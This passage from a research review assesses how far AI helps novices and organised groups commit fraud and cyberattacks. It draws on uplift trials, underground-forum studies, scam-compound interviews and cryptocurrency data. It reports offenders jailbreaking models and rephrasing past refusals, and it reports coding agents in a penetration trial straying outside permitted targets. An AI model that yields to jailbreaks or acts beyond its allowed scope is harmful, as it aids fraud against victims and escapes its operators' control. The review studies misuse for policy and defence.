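Hacking trials are larger, and their results are more mixed. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices tasks that an unskilled attacker might attempt. Across 101 attempts, people with AI-written code got almost one step further than people with only the internet (plausible range 0.16 to 1.71 steps). A task-by-task comparison of the groups was not statistically significant, probably because there were only eight tasks. People who did worse without AI gained more from it.

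*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

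Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. A trial with 78 people in each group would usually detect a rise in completion from 10% to 27% but miss much smaller gains, and only some of the participants were novices. The trial therefore does not rule out a useful benefit for novices. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. A similar effect in fraud would bring in more beginners, who might still get stuck later.

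These results looked out of date within months. In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and used chatbots from 2025.

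This is the strongest evidence that an agent can remove a barrier that a chatbot does not, although it comes from hacking. The researchers ran the agent themselves, and note that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install. Hacking also suits agents better than fraud does, because the challenges had clear solutions and no active defenders, while a scammer needs a victim to comply and a bank to react slowly.

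An agent that succeeds on such challenges may not do as well against a larger target. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned one member of each of 20 matched pairs of security testers to use a coding agent. All 40 testers spent eight hours attacking a simulated company network. Those with the agent found more valid weaknesses and reached more machines, but the same agent running alone didn't get into any of the internal machines. The best individual score came from someone without AI, and testers with the agent strayed outside the permitted targets much more often. The testers were experienced, so the trial is a better guide to how agents might help skilled offenders than to how they might help beginners. A skilled fraudster's agent might also stray, for example by contacting people who are likely to report the fraud.

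### How much refusals get in the way

Guardrails slow people down, but the trials provide little evidence that guardrails stop anyone determined. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused tasks given to them one step at a time, though the same models recognised the danger in a separate test. In the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of the participants showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

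Guardrails are probably a larger obstacle for a novice than for an experienced offender, because a novice is more likely to ask openly and guardrails catch open requests best. Rediff's report on the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026), also lists safeguards in major chatbots as a limit on some harmful uses. But guardrails did not stop most of the sellers in Squire's experiment.

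Anyone able to set up an uncensored model can avoid refusals altogether. The uncensored models in AISI's test were small, but they produced ready-to-use material more often than the average model. Holding a convincing conversation for weeks probably takes a more capable model than writing a fake profile, so guardrails on the best models may matter more for long scams than for short ones. None of these trials could measure that, because none had both a group using models with guardrails and a group using models without them.

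## What offenders say on underground forums

Posts on underground forums, where people trade tools and advice for cybercrime, show how offenders and would-be offenders choose to use AI and what they think of the results, whereas the trials measured what people can do with AI when researchers give it to them. Hughes and colleagues base their case for gradual change on the largest study of these forums.

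### How the study worked

The researchers used CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre with more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. Some of the forums cover cybercrime in general, others subjects such as stolen accounts, video game cheating and romance scams. The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread (a post and its replies) that contained one. They then dropped threads from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads, the last from December 2025.

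Words like "model" have many other uses, so a lot of these threads had little to do with AI. The researchers sorted them with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. Only 11 of the 122 topics it produced were about AI, and the researchers never counted more than 100 threads a month in them. That is very few for such a large archive, but the program also missed many threads. It assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

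The main findings come from a close reading of 3,203 threads. The researchers drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603 by searching for discussion of "vibe coding", which is describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About 80% of the threads the language model picked were relevant. The researchers also asked it to label each thread, for example as one where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but these labels were almost always wrong, so they did not use the label counts. As a result, the study does not estimate how many people AI helped to get started. Its conclusions are based on how two experienced readers interpreted the posts.

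### Two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues compare the forums with two imagined futures. They name the more extreme one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after an anime series in which crime waves seem to emerge from a networked society by themselves. In this scenario, AI agents run most of a criminal service, and people can buy the complete service on a forum as a source of income. The researchers call this a crime gang in a box. They expect it would still need some human labour, because improvised tools break and police and technology companies respond. Operators would also compete for the same servers, hijacked computers and customers.

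In the milder future, called "Vibercrime", offenders adopt AI coding help bit by bit. Skilled people work somewhat faster, and some unskilled people start selling shoddy products they can't maintain. The business models stay the same.

Even the milder scenario includes a lower barrier to entry, so evidence against a crime gang in a box doesn't show that the barrier has not fallen. For novices, the researchers' findings up to the end of 2025 fall short of even the milder scenario.

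### Chatbots made for crime

Since 2023, sellers have advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly have no guardrails and know about crime. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious AI services from 2023. Most were publicly available projects, and only 14 were for sale on underground markets, accounting for 25 of the 13,353 listings the researchers collected. The sellers had repackaged existing models, which they had either jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their guardrails) or chosen because they had none.

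One seller took in more than $28,000 in two months. Its monthly revenue was about equal to the total that van Wegberg and colleagues counted in 2017 for all criminal components except cash-out, across every market they tracked. But Lin and colleagues paid for this seller's service and two others and never received access to any of them. Some of the services they could test wrote readable phishing emails or working malicious code, though most were poor at building phishing sites. All of them ran on models that are now long out of date.

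Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in Dark AI products on the forums, mostly from people asking for free access or speculating about what the tools could do, but no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully. When the apparent developers of one much-publicised chatbot closed it, they admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Talk of Dark AI has declined since early 2024, and users have moved on to jailbreaking mainstream models.

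*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 163 threads on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Users mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced users dismissed several of the products as scams or as marketing aimed at newcomers.

Beginners are the natural customers for a chatbot that promises to do the hard parts, but they are also the least able to tell whether it works. They therefore have the same trust problem as people who buy phishing kits.

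### Coding help for people who can already code

Ordinary AI coding tools were more useful, but mainly to people who could already program. On the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, users said the tools saved time on routine code, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. They also said that users need to know what to ask for and be able to spot mistakes. One warned that without a basic grasp of programming, "you won't know what part of the code broke".

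Novices mostly kept using ready-made scripts, which sellers often give away once they become less effective. An AI that writes worse scripts therefore gives novices little extra help. More experienced users often mocked beginners who posted AI-written hacking tools.

According to the research, newcomers also seem to value the company and identity they get from a forum as much as the knowledge, and to have little interest in learning from a chatbot. This fits the theory that people learn crime from other people, though the finding probably applies more to would-be hackers than to people who only want to post fake furniture listings.

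### Spam sites, bots and romance scams

AI made the most difference in money-making schemes that already depended on automation. The table summarises what Hughes and colleagues found up to the end of 2025.

| Activity | What AI did | What still held users back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam websites that earn advertising money | Wrote articles in bulk | Editing; low search rankings; falling traffic |
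| Social media bots | Produced more varied, human-looking posts | Platforms closing accounts; careful manual set-up |
| Romance scams and paid sexual chat under a false identity | Wrote replies; produced pictures and voices | Wary victims; competition; finding people to talk to |
| Running criminal services, including cash-out | Almost nothing that users discussed | Unknown |

The returns were usually small. One common method was to have ChatGPT write e-books for sale, which often brought in a few hundred dollars a week. People still spent a lot of time copying and editing the text and making it sound human.

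In romance scams, some users wanted AI to handle more conversations at once, and others used it to make a few conversations more convincing. In 2025, one user said people had let an AI answer messages by itself, but a complicated question gave it away. Another sold sexual content under a fake face and said replying in a cloned voice helped customers trust the character. A third, writing in late 2023 about AI-generated influencers, guessed that if 5,000 forum members copied the idea, 4,995 would fail. The user thought success depended on advertising money and fake followers, which the AI didn't provide.

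Some of these markets already seem saturated. From 2024 onwards, people who run spam websites complained that they were losing visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries. Many responded by using AI to produce even more pages, which makes each page worth less.

Some romance scammers similarly said that chatbots were competing for their victims, because lonely people could now get romance or sexual conversation directly from an AI. Others said that people had become suspicious after seeing so many automated messages. One user who worked with a real woman was advised to advertise that she was real and charge more. Customers who complained could go to cheaper human chatters in the Philippines.

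Saturation of this kind could cancel out what scammers save on labour. But these explanations come from people whose income had fallen, and they can't know why a particular customer stopped replying. Subscription sites for sexual content were also growing at the time and drawing customers away.

### Guardrails from the offender's side

After late 2024, forum users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to downloadable models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers. Dupont and colleagues quote one user who told people recommending these models that a home computer would never deliver even 1% of the speed and power of a commercial model.

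Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails are working because they add enough cost and trouble to discourage large-scale crime, even though determined people get past them. This is compatible with the trials, in which refusals slowed participants but seldom stopped them. Someone who needs one answer can keep rephrasing the question, but a business that needs thousands is disrupted more if its jailbreak stops working every few days. Several jailbreaks could stop working during a single romance-baiting conversation.

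The complaints are mostly about openly criminal requests, though. Friendly conversation often needs no jailbreak. Gressel and colleagues found that moderation filters missed every one of their simulated romance scams. So scammers probably face fewer obstacles than the hackers on these forums describe.

Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well guardrails work by how much people pay to avoid them. In 2023, a forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman. Few people would pay that if any chatbot made such images on request. For fraud, a similar measure might be the price of a persuasive model that never refuses. If that price fell towards the price of an ordinary subscription, guardrails would no longer be much of a barrier.

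Offenders also worry about being watched. In the forum threads that Dupont and colleagues studied, experienced users agreed that the big AI companies cooperate with the police. One told others to treat every new chat as if they were sitting in an investigator's office. They were also suspicious of criminal AI services, which could be police traps or steal the data their customers had stolen. Running a model on one's own computer was the safest option, but also the weakest.

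### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data by seven months, to 10 July 2026, which raised the total by about 77,000 threads to 175,290. If the archive's coverage stayed the same, most of the increase came from those seven months, which would mean about 11,000 matching threads a month, up from about 2,600. The researchers don't explain the rise, and the later copy of the archive may also contain more forums or older threads.

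This update is based on 575 forum threads. From January, forum users widely adopted mainstream coding assistants, especially Claude, mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. A typical disappointment was finishing a program with AI's help and then making no money from it. Prices for software work fell, and some people who discussed their finances were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

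Forum users discussed agents more often than before, but mainly for dull administration, maintenance and running bots. Many booter operators quit because of this kind of work, but the researchers don't report that agents have made rented services more reliable.

Forum users also talked much more about phone farms, collections of real mobile phones that one operator uses to run many accounts and get around the limits technology companies place on each device. This interest suggests that accounts became the scarce resource once AI could produce as many messages as anyone wanted. Phone farms cost money and take work to maintain, so they favour people who already have a business.

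The language model picked all but 27 of the update's 575 threads, a weakness that the first study had to a lesser degree. The researchers had already found that the model's picks, taken alone, were misleading because they overrepresented discussions of AI coding and missed more common uses. The spread of coding assistants is probably real, since it matches what happened in the legal software industry, but the update may understate scammers' use of AI in their conversations.

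### Fear for their jobs

Many forum users also have legal jobs in computing, and the University of Edinburgh's summary describes them as panicking about losing those jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues think such job losses may turn out to be the most important way AI changes cybercrime. Skilled programmers who lose their jobs could move into fraud, bringing abilities that most newcomers lack. AI would then increase the number of offenders by giving people a reason to start, even if it didn't make fraud easier.

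Offenders also worry about their criminal income. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes a review by the security company Sophos of underground forums where hackers feared that AI would take their work. One malware programmer in Dupont and colleagues' data criticised AI code, then wondered whether the criticism was just a way of protecting a job. Complaints about AI from people who sell programming deserve some scepticism for the same reason.

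### Do other forums tell a different story?

Nearly half of the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied came from two forums that the larger study did not cover, which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They searched with tools from Flare, a company that sells information about cybercrime, and found 12,707 threads. They kept 163 after removing irrelevant threads, pornography, supposed crypto-trading robots and plain lists of AI tools.

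They judged that in the first half of 2025, offenders were still at the stage of curiosity and experiment. They used a theory of how innovations spread, in which a few innovators (about 2.5% of users) go first, followed by early adopters (13.5%) and then the majority. Adoption typically follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly. A slow start is therefore weak evidence of how far AI will spread, because an innovation that later takes off can look the same at this stage as one that fails.

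Forum users had more ideas for adapting AI to scams than to malware. They discussed rehearsing a deception with a chatbot and giving call-centre workers live suggestions for what to say to a victim. In May 2025, a seller on one of the vetted forums advertised an AI caller that would phone victims, speak like a real person and transfer them to the buyer's call centre. Another user planned to release a similar program for free.

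Van Wegberg and colleagues had found no one selling the service of persuading victims by phone, so these adverts may be the first signs that it is becoming available to buy. But Dupont and colleagues don't show that the caller worked or that anyone bought it. Another member of the same forum warned that a seller could build such a product to send himself every stolen password. Sophos researchers gathered adverts for AI-enabled criminal tools but did not verify the claimed capabilities either.

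*All the Pieces Matter!* also measured how often people mentioned AI in the nine fraud communities it studied. A search of about 373,000 posts and comments for 32 terms, mostly product names, found 1,102 mentions (0.30%). Monthly mentions rose about 20-fold after ChatGPT's release, but 62% of all mentions were in the hacking community. The bank fraud and money laundering communities had eight in total. These two communities are small, but they would have had about 30 if people there had mentioned AI as often as in the communities that discuss fraud methods.

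The first mention in the laundering community came in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Members have plenty of questions, since posts there get more replies than anywhere else in the sample, but they weren't asking about AI. This supports the view that AI helps least with cash-out. However, the search could have missed some AI use, because someone who uses AI to write messages to victims has no reason to name the product, and the search terms did not include "AI agent". The researchers say they cannot tell whether AI has reached its limit in these communities, has yet to arrive, or is something people there keep to themselves.

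Several security companies describe a similar pattern. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says that criminals use AI to speed up routine tasks and have not embraced autonomous systems as expected. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* finds that most criminals prefer to misuse existing models because building their own is slower, more expensive and less reliable. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports that criminals also share tools and access to scale up existing kinds of fraud. Security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate these threats, so their restrained accounts are somewhat more credible.

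### What silence can show

Hughes and colleagues base much of their conclusion on the scarcity of AI-based guides and services. The strength of that evidence depends on whose gains are being considered.

The scarcity of guides and services on open forums can be fairly good evidence that agents don't greatly help novices, yet nearly worthless as evidence about organised groups, which keep their methods private. Some invented figures show why. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that agents greatly help novices and that they don't. The chance of finding so few guides and services might be 20% if agents did help and 90% if they didn't. That person should then lower the probability of a large gain for novices from 50% to about 18%. For professional groups, the same scarcity might be 80% likely even if agents helped them a lot, so the probability of a large gain would fall only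 from 50% to 47%.

Novices on underground forums ask basic questions, beg for free tools and complain when something fails, and anyone who wants to sell to them has to advertise where they can see it. Experienced offenders say less. Dupont and colleagues note that even members of vetted forums may keep their best ideas to themselves, and that some of the posts may come from police or security analysts posing as criminals.

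People may also discuss a technique less because they have learned to use it. Talk about using AI to write articles peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that users had worked out how to do it and no longer needed advice. But that topic had an early burst of shared tips, which AI agents for running scams had not had by the end of 2025.

The biggest gap in the forum evidence may be people who never visit a forum. Fraudsters who wanted a phishing kit had to find a seller, but now they can ask a chatbot for help. Forum members complain that their communities are shrinking, and they partly blame Google's AI summaries. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that conversations may have moved to chat apps and YouTube, and that the real innovation may be happening among AI enthusiasts outside the cybercrime scene. If AI is bringing in new fraudsters with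 no interest in hacker culture, studies of hacker forums will miss most of them.

The data also end before the models of autumn 2026. Some of the complaints could soon be out of date, especially the one that beginners can't repair AI-written code, since newer agents test and fix more of their own work. Others have little to do with how good the model is, because a better model does not stop a platform from closing accounts and may make victims even more suspicious.

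Later reports suggest that agents have become more common, at least in hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a 67% rise in criminal discussion of AI agents. Bitsight also found an autonomous hacking tool, running on stolen access to AI services, for sale on criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues had taken the absence of such products as evidence. A month later, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study that found criminals using autonomous agents to carry out attack campaigns. Neither report shows that beginners are running frauds this way, but both make it risky to assume that what was seen on the forums in July was still true at the end of the year.

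Researchers can get around offenders' silence on forums by looking at what they type into AI tools. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes logs of prompts to mainstream coding agents that the security company Cisco Talos collected from offenders' own computers. People have less reason to boast or keep secrets in a private prompt than in a forum post. The logs probably overrepresent careless offenders, though, because careful ones are less likely to leave their records where a security company can find them.

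## Organised scam operations: insider interviews and the markets that supply them

Large scam groups don't explain their methods on open forums, but former workers sometimes describe them after getting out. Gressel and colleagues, who ran the week-long texting experiment, also interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145, 115 had done the low-level work of messaging victims, most after traffickers brought them to a scam compound. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

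The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two of them independently sorted a shared set of interviews by theme and mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample isn't random, and it probably includes too many people from compounds that charities already knew about. People who have left a compound also can't describe what it does now.

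### How a compound divides the work

Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of romance-baiting hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers message strangers and learn their age, job, city, family situation and investment experience in the first few conversations. Managers then decide who is worth more time. In the line stage, workers send friendly messages in character every day for weeks or months. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties with a job in the beauty industry, chosen because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it.

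In the sinker stage, the worker hands the victim over to senior staff, who put the victim on a fake investment platform, allow small withdrawals of "profits", then press for larger deposits. When the victim tries to take the money out, the staff invent fees and account problems.

Herley's model predicts the sorting in the first stage. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because each conversation may take weeks of labour.

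The researchers worked out the roles in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing figures confirmed by human resources staff. Workers in the hook and line stages made up 87% of the division. The other 13% managed them, ran the sinker stage, laundered the money and looked after the technology.

That is one way to divide the work, and the researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines alone. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in prisons, apartments, villas and small offices as well as compounds, and a group of ten people in a villa may divide its work quite differently.

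Scam compounds had standardised the hook and line work before chatbots arrived. A Malaysian survivor said workers had scripts and "just had to copy and paste", although they also got extensive training in how to manipulate people. New workers needed no experience. The compounds could therefore already make up for a novice's lack of skill with scripts, training and threats, at least for people they could force to work.

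### What insiders used AI for

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They most often used it to translate messages, polish a rough draft into a particular style and draft replies from the chat history. Workers copied the text in and out by hand. At least 75% of the interviewees also described brief video calls with a swapped face.

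Fewer than 35% described uses closer to automation. Some groups had AI write many variations of an opening message, and some managers handed out prompts that had worked well. Others ran small tests in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once.

If the 34 people were a random sample, the fact that all of them used ChatGPT would mean that at least about 92% of insiders did. The sample wasn't random, and several of the 34 may have worked in the same place. But even a biased sample would be unlikely to be unanimous if AI were still rare in compounds. According to Dupont and colleagues, forum users were still curious about AI and experimenting with it in early 2025, so organised groups seem to have been well ahead of them.

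Daily use of AI doesn't show how much the groups gained from it. Translation probably brought the clearest gain, because it let workers target people in Spanish, Arabic or Portuguese without speaking the language. But groups still look for people with language skills. The Associated Press's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026) cites the UN's migration agency, which says that many trafficked workers are educated English speakers. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* mentions efforts to recruit workers from Europe and North America. Syndicates would have little reason to recruit these workers if software had made language skills worthless.

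None of the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described a group that had fully automated the line stage or a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. People also still handled the sinker stage. It is short, and a mistake there can waste weeks of work, so syndicates give it to their most skilled staff.

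### At most 7.7 times fewer staff

The formula for the most that free labour can save also applies to staff numbers. If AI replaced everyone in the hook and line stages, the division's staff would fall by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, from 300 to 39.

Costs would fall by much less, because AI would replace the cheapest workers. In an invented example, each of the 261 hook and line workers costs the group $600 a month, including food, a bed and a share of the cost of guards. Each of the 39 senior staff costs $3,000. Accounts, software, rent and payments for protection cost another $150,000 a month.

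| Cost | Per month | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hook and line workers | $156,600 | 37% |
| Senior staff | $117,000 | 28% |
| Everything else | $150,000 | 35% |

With these figures, AI that cost nothing would cut the group's costs by a factor of 1.6, or 1.3 if the workers cost $300 a month. Groups that exploit their workers more brutally can therefore save less money by replacing them.

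Scam groups have other reasons to replace trafficked workers. These workers escape and talk to the police, which can lead to a raid, and an operation with 39 people is easier to hide and move. Fortune (2025) reports that experts also worry foreign governments may lose interest in scam syndicates once fewer of their own citizens are at risk of trafficking.

Automation could also change who can run such a scam. A former senior specialist already knows how to get money out of a victim, but can't start a competing business without workers to supply victims. An agent that handled the first two stages would remove much of that obstacle. There would then be more scam groups, with the new ones run by former insiders rather than novices.

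Groups can instead keep their workers and have each one handle more victims. Senior staff then become the bottleneck, because every promising victim has to pass through them. If AI doubled the number of people who reached the sinker stage, the group would have to train more specialists or let some victims go.

### Is trafficked labour still cheaper?

The insiders' comparison of costs dates from 2024 and 2025, and AI has since become much cheaper. If a trafficked worker costs $10 a day and sends 1,000 messages in that time, each message costs one cent. Squire's short AI conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, so a single reply cost well under a cent. A romance-baiting reply costs more, because the model has to read a summary of the previous weeks each time. Even so, price is probably no longer the obstacle it was in 2024.

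But AI also lowers the labour cost of each message. If software lets the same worker send 5,000 messages a day, that cost falls to a fifth of a cent. Replacing the worker entirely would save only that amount, and a group might pay it to keep someone who notices the AI's mistakes. So the productivity gains from AI could delay full automation.

The best-documented case from 2026 is that of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation with the television programme FRONTLINE, reports that he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once across dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked around with electric batons. Records he smuggled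 out indicate that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month.

The software in the compound used American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini, to work across dozens of languages and to monitor the workers. An agent that held 100 conversations by itself would replace one cheap worker who already holds that many, so it would not multiply this worker's output by 100. However, most of the 50,000 people probably never replied, and four days is much shorter than the weeks or months that other insiders described.

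Other reports suggest that the workforce has not shrunk. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, gives a September 2026 estimate that at least 300,000 people work in scam centres. In July, the migration agency told Associated Press that its caseload was growing. Associated Press found at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar on satellite images taken since a crackdown in autumn 2025. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that police had found trafficking victims of 66 nationalities by early 2025 and of nearly 80 by the end of that year.

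These figures are evidence against the idea that AI was already replacing scam workers on a large scale in mid-2026. However, they lag behind events, since a charity or police force may not meet a trafficking victim until long after the recruitment. They would also miss any group that relies on AI agents and works from an ordinary apartment, because it has no trafficked workers to rescue and no compound to photograph.

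*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on finding the workers. Burns Koven heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, after adjusting for trend and season. This suggests that the scams still rely on people, but it's unclear at which stage, because the drop might reflect absent senior staff or launderers rather than absent chat workers. If the drop disappeared in the next few years, that would be a good sign that agents had taken over more of the work.

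### What scam groups buy

Compounds buy many of their supplies from other criminals. A UN official quoted by DVB (2026) said the networks' "operating model looks like corporate franchising", with specialised departments for laundering, trafficking and data harvesting. INTERPOL describes groups in Eastern Europe that sell phishing kits to scam centres in Southeast Asia, and those centres use networks in South Asia to launder the money.

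Much of this trade goes through "guarantee" marketplaces on messaging apps, many of them in Chinese. These marketplaces advertise vendors and hold the buyer's payment until the vendor delivers. According to Burns Koven, vendors there sell lists of potential victims, social media accounts, web hosting, face-altering technology, AI software and laundering services. Ratings and reviews also ease the trust problem that Lusthaus describes.

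The sums are far larger than on the dark-web markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, where sales of digital crime goods came to at least $15 million in six years. One Cambodian marketplace handled an estimated $24 billion or more in four years, according to OCCRP's *UN*. The larger figure includes stolen money being laundered as well as payments for tools, so the gap doesn't prove that the supply trade grew a thousandfold. It still suggests that counting sales on English-language dark-web markets gave a very incomplete picture of what organised groups could buy.

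The US Treasury cut that marketplace off from the American financial system in 2025, and the messaging app Telegram removed some of its accounts. Many of its vendors then advertised elsewhere, and most had never relied on a single marketplace.

The published prices and volumes look like this:

| What groups buy | Price or volume | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of an investment site, with its source code | A little over $200 | Gressel and colleagues |
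| An identity for setting up a social media or dating profile | $70–$100 | Gressel and colleagues |
| A face-swapping package for a year | About $3,000 | TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) |
| Fake websites from one phishing service | About 200,000 sites in 20 days | Burns Koven |
| Laundering by Chinese-language networks in 2025 | $16.1 billion | Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) |

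The prices are single quotes from an insider or an advert, so they can't show whether supplies are getting cheaper. Prices tracked over several years would help show AI's effect. If AI were making identities and accounts plentiful, their prices should fall. If it were producing more messages than there are accounts to send them from, account prices should rise. The growing interest in phone farms on forums suggests the second, but no one seems to have published the price data needed to settle the question.

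Even single prices show that a fake investment site was not much of a barrier. A novice with $300 could buy one, and an agent that built it for free would save them about $200. Two dozen profiles at $70 to $100 each would cost more, $1,680 to $2,400 in total, so the accounts for one worker like Koorimannil could cost as much as several months of that worker's keep in the example above.

The phishing service had already automated the first steps of a scam with ordinary software, so its customers needed no AI agent for them. It offered hundreds of templates for fake websites, along with tools to set up web addresses. The 200,000 sites attracted more than a million potential victims in at least 121 countries. That is only around five people per site, so each site was probably meant to be used only until somebody took it down.

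### Where the 4.5-times figure comes from

In its press release, INTERPOL presented the 4.5-times figure for the profits of AI-enhanced fraud as a plain fact. The full assessment is slightly more careful, since it says "estimated to be", and it gives a single source for the number, a Chainalysis report from January 2026. Burns Koven set out the underlying figures for a US Senate committee in the same month:

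| | Scams that paid AI vendors in cryptocurrency | Other scams | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average number of payments received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

These figures are for revenue, not profit, because Chainalysis can see what a scam receives but not what it spends on workers, accounts and protection. An operation with 4.5 times the revenue could have more or less than 4.5 times the profit.

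Another problem with the comparison is that the "other" scams probably include many AI users. The first group contains operations that sent cryptocurrency to AI vendors, often Chinese sellers on Telegram who offer face-swapping, deepfakes and language models. The second contains everyone else, including any group that pays for an ordinary ChatGPT subscription by card. Burns Koven says that many scams buy AI through traditional payment channels, and all 34 of the insiders that Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT.

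Groups that buy specialised AI may earn more only because richer groups are more likely to buy it. Suppose large operations take in $5 million each and small ones $500,000, and AI makes no difference to either. If large operations make up 60% of those that pay AI vendors and 5% of those that don't, average revenue is $3.2 million in the first group and $725,000 in the second. The first figure is about 4.4 times the second, almost exactly the ratio Chainalysis found.

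Two other numbers in the testimony make this explanation more likely. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Buying a phishing kit doesn't multiply a scammer's income by 688, so these comparisons mostly reflect the difference between professional operations and tiny ones. The AI comparison probably does too, at least partly. Large operations also make more payments, so Chainalysis has more chances to spot one to an AI vendor.

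Burns Koven reads the figures as a sign that AI helps scammers reach more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first claim better than the second. Dividing revenue per day by payments per day gives about $138 per payment for the scams linked to AI vendors and $133 for the others. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it gives no evidence that victims of the AI-linked scams send more each time. Nearly all of the gap in daily revenue comes from the number of payments, and a larger workforce would also produce more payments.

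Chainalysis could use its existing data to test whether AI raises scam operations' revenue. It could track operations' revenue before and after their first payment to an AI vendor and compare it with that of similar operations that hadn't yet bought anything. If revenue rose only among the buyers, and only after the purchase, AI would be a much more plausible cause. Even then, an operation might have bought AI because it was already expanding for other reasons.

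So the 4.5-times figure is weak evidence about uplift and almost no evidence about the barrier to entry, since it doesn't distinguish new offenders from established ones. In its assessment, INTERPOL describes the people behind financial fraud as highly organised, skilled and adaptable, but also says that low start-up costs attract people from many economic backgrounds. Both could be true if newcomers mostly join existing groups, or if police seldom investigate small operators.

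### An index of adoption

TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, has tried to measure how widely criminals use AI. Its index scores four types of crime from 0 to 100, based on how common AI is in each, how many stages of the crime involve it, and how advanced the use is. The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams scored highest and are the only type the company calls "mature".

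The score depends partly on judgement, because the company's own experts chose a number where it couldn't measure AI use directly. A rise from 28 to 54 therefore doesn't mean that AI use has roughly doubled. The company also sells tools for investigating this kind of crime.

The index also measures adoption, not uplift. TRM Labs says AI is lowering the barrier to entry, but none of the three components records whether offenders are new to crime.

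The share of scam reports in which AI was part of the scam has grown about 13-fold since 2022, according to TRM Labs. Reports that mention AI at all have grown 25-fold, but TRM Labs attributes about half of that rise to victims who asked a chatbot whether they had been cheated. ChatGPT barely existed in 2022, so a large multiple was almost inevitable.

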